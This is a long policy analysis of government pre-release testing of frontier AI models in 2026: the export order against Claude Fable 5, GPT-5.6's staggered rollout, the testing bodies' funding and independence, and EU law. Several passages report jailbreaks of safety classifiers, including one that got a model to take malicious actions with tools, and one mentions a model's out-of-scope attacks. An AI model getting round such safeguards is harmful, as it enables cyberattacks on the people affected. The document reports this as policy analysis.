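Suppose that keeping a promise would delay a release, and that the delay would cost the company an amount D. If it breaks the promise instead, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and being found out costs B in lost customers, angry officials and departing staff. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

D < p × B

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a company's lead in capability lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a company delayed its launch for the full 30-day access period in the June 2026 executive order, for example, and its rivals kept to their own schedules, a typical lead would shrink from 49 days to 19, a loss of 61%. The delay would eliminate any lead shorter than 30 days.

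If each day in the lead is worth the same amount, we can measure the penalty for a broken promise in days of lead. The table shows how large the penalty has to be before a company is better off keeping its promise.

| Delay to the release | Breach certain to be found out | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days of lead | 60 | 300 |
| 10 days | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 days | 2 | 4 | 20 |

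With a 30-day delay and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, being caught would have to harm the company as much as losing six typical leads to deter a breach. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro brought it bad press and an open letter, which probably did far less harm than that. The table also helps to explain why vague or secret terms are so weak. If outsiders can't recognise a breach, the chance of discovery, p, is close to zero, and hardly any penalty is large enough.

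An open-ended pause hurts a company much more than a month's wait, because the company can't know how many leads it will lose. If it publicly rewrites its pledge to pause, it faces only some criticism. This may be why companies have weakened these pledges while continuing to publish frameworks and system cards.

The calculation leaves out that founders and engineers may care about safety for its own sake, and that a company that breaks its word once will find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. How much a company loses by waiting also depends on what its rivals do. If every company waited 30 days, each rival's next model would arrive 30 days later too, and the leader would keep its full seven weeks. Anthropic's complaint about unilateral commitments is strongest here, because a delay that would hurt a company acting alone could hurt it much less if all its rivals accepted the same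 delay.

Giving testers access also need not delay a release. They can work on a nearly finished copy while the company finishes its filters, writes the system card and prepares its servers. SecureBio, for example, finished its work on GPT-5.5 two weeks before the system card appeared. If a government's 30 days fall entirely within this final preparation, D is close to zero, and even mild embarrassment over breaking the promise is enough to make it worth keeping.

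Checking a fix is harder to fit in before launch. If testers report a jailbreak five days before launch, engineers need three days to fix it, and the testers need another four to attack the new version, the launch slips by two days. By the table's calculation, if the company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught skipping the second test, waiting makes financial sense only if being caught would lose it at least 20 days of lead. A company might therefore willingly give testers an early copy but refuse them the extra two days, as may have happened to UK AISI with GPT-5.5.

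## How the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened against two leading AI companies within two weeks. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreigners. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers before releasing it publicly. Both companies had involved officials well before release, so the cases are useful evidence of what early access leads to when the government objects.

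### What testers knew before Fable 5 went on sale

Like the later 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model under two names. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers detected requests about hacking or biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on these classifiers. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

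On 9 June, the day of the release, UK AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted that within a few hours of getting access, his team had built a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the institute's testing was short, and a few more days might have produced one.

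Anthropic told the US government about the planned release several times and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The American testers' findings from those weeks do not seem to be public.

### From a phone call to an export order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 just after its release and found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about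 the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, by then co-chair of a presidential advisory council, said the administration had asked Amodei to "fix the jailbreak or de-deploy the model" and Amodei had refused, according to The Next Web (2026).

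Anthropic did not announce a fix until 30 June, so it probably could not have produced one in 90 minutes. In practice, it had to choose between withdrawing the models and refusing. It could have paused access while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the restriction. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, including Americans.

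The models went offline for Americans too because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. So the order applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as much as to one in Paris, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Closing the models to everyone was therefore the only safe way to comply.

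### What the government feared and why Anthropic objected

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's reasons are known mostly from later remarks by officials and advisers. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

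The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for the government's concern. Anthropic itself had decided that the version of Fable without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, they would in effect have that version.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was too narrow to do that. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by using Fable 5. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security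 company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

Anthropic chose both the comparison and the reviewer. But officials had the same report and could have repeated the tests, and they don't seem to have published a different result. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak by itself was weak grounds for withdrawing the model. UK AISI's jailbreak seems more serious because it got the model to take malicious actions, and Davies had described it publicly three days before the order.

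The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to bypass. A dispute over who was getting Mythos may explain that. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

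Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

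### Using export law to stop a release

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said that these letters did not require their approval and that they had not reviewed this one.

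*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds for the restrictions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods or technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the concern about military-intelligence use, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

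It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. When a person asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back text, not its weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

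The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce might answer that access could gradually hand over the technology, because a foreign company can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make access to compiled software a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

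Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more generous to the government. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about carrying out a cyberattack might count as such information. On that theory, Commerce could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop those answers, so the legal case would depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

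Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether the letter is lawful.

### How the two models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week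 government standoff*.

So the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model. They could check a list of a hundred organisations, but had to rely on the classifiers for the general public.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker might still get past it, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help the attacker.

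The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and programmers whose requests it blocks get answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement did not say how often this happens, so readers can't weigh these false alarms against the 99%. If the jailbreak really exposed nothing that other models lacked, customers got a worse product for very little added safety.

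According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Commerce issued its order. However, CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety relays reports that, earlier in June, administration officials had told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public. CAISI could also have found the classifiers very strong and still thought it unsafe to rely on them for a model this dangerous.

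Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. A new jailbreak or a new list of foreign customers could change that evaluation, and BIS could send another letter as quickly as it sent the first. Anthropic seems to have understood this. After Commerce lifted the controls, the company was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could have Mythos 5.

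### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments on the day the controls ended:

1. It will give government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the testers.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
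3. It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests and research.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The promise to share repaired safeguards is the most useful, because it addresses UK AISI's inability to properly check OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic set no minimum testing period, and it decides which models "materially advance" the frontier. It also did not promise to wait for the government's results before releasing a model.

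These commitments have an advantage over most voluntary promises because Anthropic might face consequences for breaking them. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, Commerce would have a reason to look at the models again. It is also hard to call the commitments voluntary, since the company made them to get the restrictions lifted.

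Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The score depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The resulting scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for added ability and for breadth. It might score high for being easy to find, because it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

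A shared scale might have helped the two sides argue more precisely on 12 June about how serious the jailbreak was. It would not have settled what score justifies taking a model away from its users. Companies wrote the scale, and the government has not said it would be bound by it.

### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure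 that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve each customer. OpenAI placed the model below its Critical threshold for hacking, which marks the most dangerous class, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not build a complete working attack by itself in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. It did find flaws and some of the parts needed for an attack.

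CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In a statement included in Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Less than four weeks earlier, another official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

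OpenAI's compliance was legally voluntary. It received a request, with no licence requirement or stated penalty, and could have released the model to everyone on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but that complying was "the strongest path to broader availability".

OpenAI had reason to think so, because Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, with no date for its return. Suppose OpenAI expected complying to keep its model off the market for two weeks, and feared that an export order would keep it off for two months. Judged only by days on the market, complying was the better choice if OpenAI put the chance of an order above about 23% (14 days out of 60). A company planning to go public would also want to avoid an open fight with the government. In July, Kessler more or less confirmed the threat when he told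 Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

### Did early access fail?

The government had weeks to examine Fable 5 but objected only after the public had started using it. British hospitals and companies lost access to the model overnight, according to the British MP Tom Tugendhat. If officials had raised the same concern on 5 June, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before anyone depended on the model. The late objection was a failure, but it doesn't show that the testing failed. UK AISI found a promising line of attack in a few hours. If CAISI did judge the original safeguards to be extraordinarily strong, its testers may not have missed anything important either.

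Early testing could not have found every jailbreak, because far more people attack a model once it is on sale. Governments and companies should expect some to surface after release. In June, nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before someone acted, so UK AISI's finding led to no visible action, while Amazon's led to the shutdown of two products.

The process went better with GPT-5.6. Officials had seen the model early and objected before the launch, so no customer lost a tool they were already using. The delay also gave outsiders time to find problems. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards during the preview and found them weaker than those of the best models. Early access seems to work much better when officials decide what they want before the release date.

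### How far the government's power reaches

Commerce removed two models from the world market in less than five hours, and the White House limited a third without issuing an order. These actions are strong evidence that the government has some power over releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. That slightly overstates the government's control, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 without formal permission, and officials intervened only afterwards.

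The power also has gaps. Export controls apply to foreigners, and the order became a total ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including any who were criminals. Export rules also exempt some published software, and the Commerce Department can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Export controls work best against a company like Anthropic, which keeps its weights private and obeys the order while disputing it.

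A company that challenged the government in court might do better. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. But even a legally doubtful order is effective for a while, because a lawsuit takes time and a lead over competitors typically lasts only about seven weeks. By the time a company won its case, its competitors could have caught up.

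### Power without published criteria

The main argument for the way the government acted is that it needed to move quickly. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid, most people would have wanted the model offline that evening, and would not have wanted officials to publish the details first. But officials could have kept the technical details secret and still told Anthropic in writing what the problem was and what would count as fixing it.

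Other companies know that a "Mythos-like" model attracts attention, but they don't know which test result makes a model Mythos-like or how to appeal. Roytburg and Nolan cite Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that the United States has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, also objected that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone.

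The secrecy also gives competitors an incentive to report a model's flaws to the government instead of the developer. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government can now switch off a model whenever anyone reports a flaw. Every current model has flaws, so a rival could find one to report, and without a published standard the developer would struggle to show that it was trivial.

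The government also lacked any remedy milder than a shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies. Fable 5 could already hand risky requests to an older model. Officials might have asked Anthropic to do that with every request involving computer security until the new classifier was ready. This would have annoyed programmers, but people using Fable 5 for anything else could have kept working.

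## Whether government testers are independent and well equipped

Government testers can miss a fault because they lack the people, computing power or time to find it, or the security clearance to know what a dangerous answer looks like. They can also find a fault and play it down because they fear that the company might not invite them back or that a politician might sack their director. Someone told only that a model "passed" can't tell whether either has happened.

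### Money, people and time

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

The AP story calls CAISI "tiny" but gives no headcount. If the centre spent half its budget on staff, at $250,000 each including overheads, it could employ 20 people. It had been completing about two evaluations a month. Spending the whole budget on evaluations at that rate would allow a little over $400,000 each, but CAISI also has to work on standards.

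Designing a good test takes skilled people a long time, even though running one can be cheap. UK AISI needed five months to build its hardest simulated network. Testers also have to look at how a model reached its result. When an agent books a flight, for example, a test that checks only the final booking could miss a huge mistake along the way, according to Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluations researcher quoted by AP. There is still no standard process for testing agents in the real world.

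Despite UK AISI's larger budget, several of its staff have reportedly taken time off with stress and received counselling (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

| What testers need | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year |
| Computing power | Anthropic has promised some for government tests | Enough to give a model 100 million tokens per attempt |
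| Time | No public minimum | No public minimum; less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Access to secrets | Can test in classified settings with specialists from other agencies | Sits inside government; little public detail |
| Secure leadership | No permanent director from July 2026 to at least November | Henry de Zoete was director in September 2026 |
| Freedom to publish | Officials halted its public assessments in June 2026 | Publishes selected results, including unflattering ones |
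| Distance from companies | Needs their consent to test | Needs their consent to test |
| Distance from politicians | White House officials reportedly help to manage it | Part of the government, and exposed to pressure from Washington |

### Three heads in four months

CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, held the post for a year and oversaw the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports.

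In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and replaced him within days. The department says it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Other accounts attribute Burns's departure to the White House. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, says that Burns was already leading CAISI when the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic. These accounts are more convincing than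 the department's because the department doesn't explain why it changed its mind about someone it had just hired.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In the April statement that Mitchell quotes, the Commerce Department announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not describe the appointment as temporary. The official's account and the announcement could both be true if the department needed to replace Burns quickly.

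Raman became acting director while still running NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. An acting director with a second full-time job is in a weak position to refuse a request from the White House or to insist that a company hand over the final version of a model.

### Hiring testers from the companies

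The removal of Burns raises a problem for any testing body, because relatively few people have trained a frontier model or attacked one with full knowledge of how it works, and many of them work for the companies. If a government refused to hire them, its testers would be independent but easier to fool. People who leave an institute for a company can also be useful, because they know what government testers look for and can fix those faults earlier.

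A tester may own shares in a former employer, go easy on old friends, or hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that involve the company. That works well when the person is one tester among many, but it would have worked badly for Burns because he had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers with which CAISI had announced agreements when Commerce chose him.

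There was a reasonable case against making Burns director. But if the Post's account is right, the White House objected to one company that the administration was in a dispute with. That gives CAISI's staff reason to worry about which companies are in favour, whereas a conflict-of-interest rule would apply to all companies equally.

Britain has had a similar argument about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, whose chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining in the post. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked what would protect commercially valuable information and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. UK AISI could usefully answer the same questions about its own staff. Making testers wait before joining a company they have tested,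 and banning them from holding its shares, would deal with the worst conflicts, but both rules make it harder to recruit people whom companies can pay far more.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. The centre kept testing privately. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials also told it to remove its May announcement of agreements to work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Quartz confirms that the details disappeared from its website. There is no sign that the removal cancelled the agreements.

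White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the order's implementation and that "the entire administration is working closely together". But some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

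A short pause in publishing was defensible because the agencies were designing a secret hacking benchmark, and a public report could have revealed what they planned to measure. That reason applies much less to reports on other risks, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users, and it should have weakened once the administration finalised its framework at the start of August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

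The halt may not have been complete, since UK AISI's list of publications includes a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from July. It would be worrying if CAISI could publish results about Chinese models that trail American ones but not about the American models, though one report isn't enough to show that such a policy exists.

OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with officials and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI may think that competent testing is good for everyone. It may also want testing to stay with a civilian office that can't block releases, rather than move to the security officials who might take over. In either case, CAISI now relies for some of its political support on a company whose models it tests.

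### Closer to the White House

By October, CAISI had become CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The administration doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly. The name matters much less than who gives the staff instructions.

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns joined and left. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made.

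Four weeks later AP reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his advisers.

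The official reason deserves some weight, because testing is of little use if the people who decide never hear the results. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Commerce ordered the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with officials, and Fall held technical meetings in Washington the following week. If he had held them before the order, officials might have learned sooner how serious the jailbreak was. Supporters of the move also told AP that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

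But staff could brief the White House without taking instructions from it. An informal arrangement is especially risky because it may leave no record of who asked for a finding to be changed. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Officials might also exaggerate a finding about a company they dislike, and outsiders could not tell.

Ties to particular officials can also end suddenly. Cairncross lost his job in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, succeeded him. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials to do the job well. So for at least part of 2026, the president's own side doubted the expertise of the man who had been deciding what CAISI's experts could publish.

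### Which government gets the model first

UK AISI's larger budget does not guarantee it access to American models. In September 2026 it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled it out.

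On 25 September Koopman reported in City AM that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, described the request as a change of policy. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, and OpenAI declined to comment.

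The American position has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in banks and power stations is most dangerous before anyone has repaired those flaws, and each additional group with access could leak it. But testing in turn leaves later testers less time. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 September and plans to launch it on 10 October. Both governments would have 39 days if they tested at the same time, but UK AISI would have only nine if it had to wait while the Americans tested for 30.

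Americans would also lose from that. While CAISI is not publishing, UK AISI is the main government source of public findings about American models. It published its account of GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks three days after the City AM story, which is good evidence that neither OpenAI's goodwill nor the dispute with Washington had silenced it.

Access has at least partly resumed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is Google's model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is weak evidence of a reversal. Stronger evidence came in December, when UK AISI published results for a pre-release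 version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayan did not say whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

He also did not claim that the problem was solved for good. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was also due to argue that Britain should develop more technology of its own. That might eventually give the British government something to bargain with, but UK AISI would still need permission to test a model made in California.

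The institute also faces political pressures at home. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, used his trip to the United Nations in September to propose a leading role for it in AI safety, so a public quarrel with Washington over access would have been awkward for him. A government spokesperson stressed continued cooperation in a statement carried by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. There is no public evidence that ministers have asked UK AISI to soften a finding. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then offered a date during a recess, when members were unavailable.

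### What an unpublished result is worth

Testers get deeper access when they keep what they learn confidential and work closely with companies. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor its users. It would probably have shared less if it had expected UK AISI to publish everything. Other government agencies might also keep their weapons specialists away from a testing centre that published every detail.

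The drawback is that the public can't tell what a missing report means. Suppose one model in five still has a serious fault when government testers finish with it. If the testers never publish, the chance that a model without a report has a serious fault stays at 20%. If they instead publish 80% of their clean results but only 20% of the bad ones, then of every 100 models, 16 clean ones and 16 faulty ones would have no report, so a model without a report would have a 50% chance of a serious fault. The public doesn't know the real numbers for either institute.

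AP compares AI testing with car safety, where American officials crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because a full report on a hacking test might help a hacker, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But testers could keep the method secret and still publish which version of the model they tested, when they tested it, and whether they had a serious objection when the company released it.

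They could also fix the publication date before the tests begin. Officials could still pressure the testers to soften a sentence, but journalists and legislators would notice if the report didn't appear on the promised day and would know what to ask for. UK AISI could do this with little change to its current practice. CAISI would first need the White House to let it publish again.

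## What a legal duty adds

People who call for "mandatory testing" may want a law that requires a company to test its model, publish the results, let an outside auditor check its work, give a government agency access to the model, or wait for approval before release. A company could do the first four and still release a model that every tester thought dangerous. Most laws passed so far impose only one or two of these duties, and of the main laws, only China's requires approval before release.

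### Europe: a duty to test, and access on demand

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers of these models must "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

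The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each new model, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It doesn't need them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but can show its compliance in another way.

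Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires an evaluation without specifying who must do it. The call for outside evaluators comes from the code, so a company that had not signed the code could argue that its own staff had tested the model well enough.

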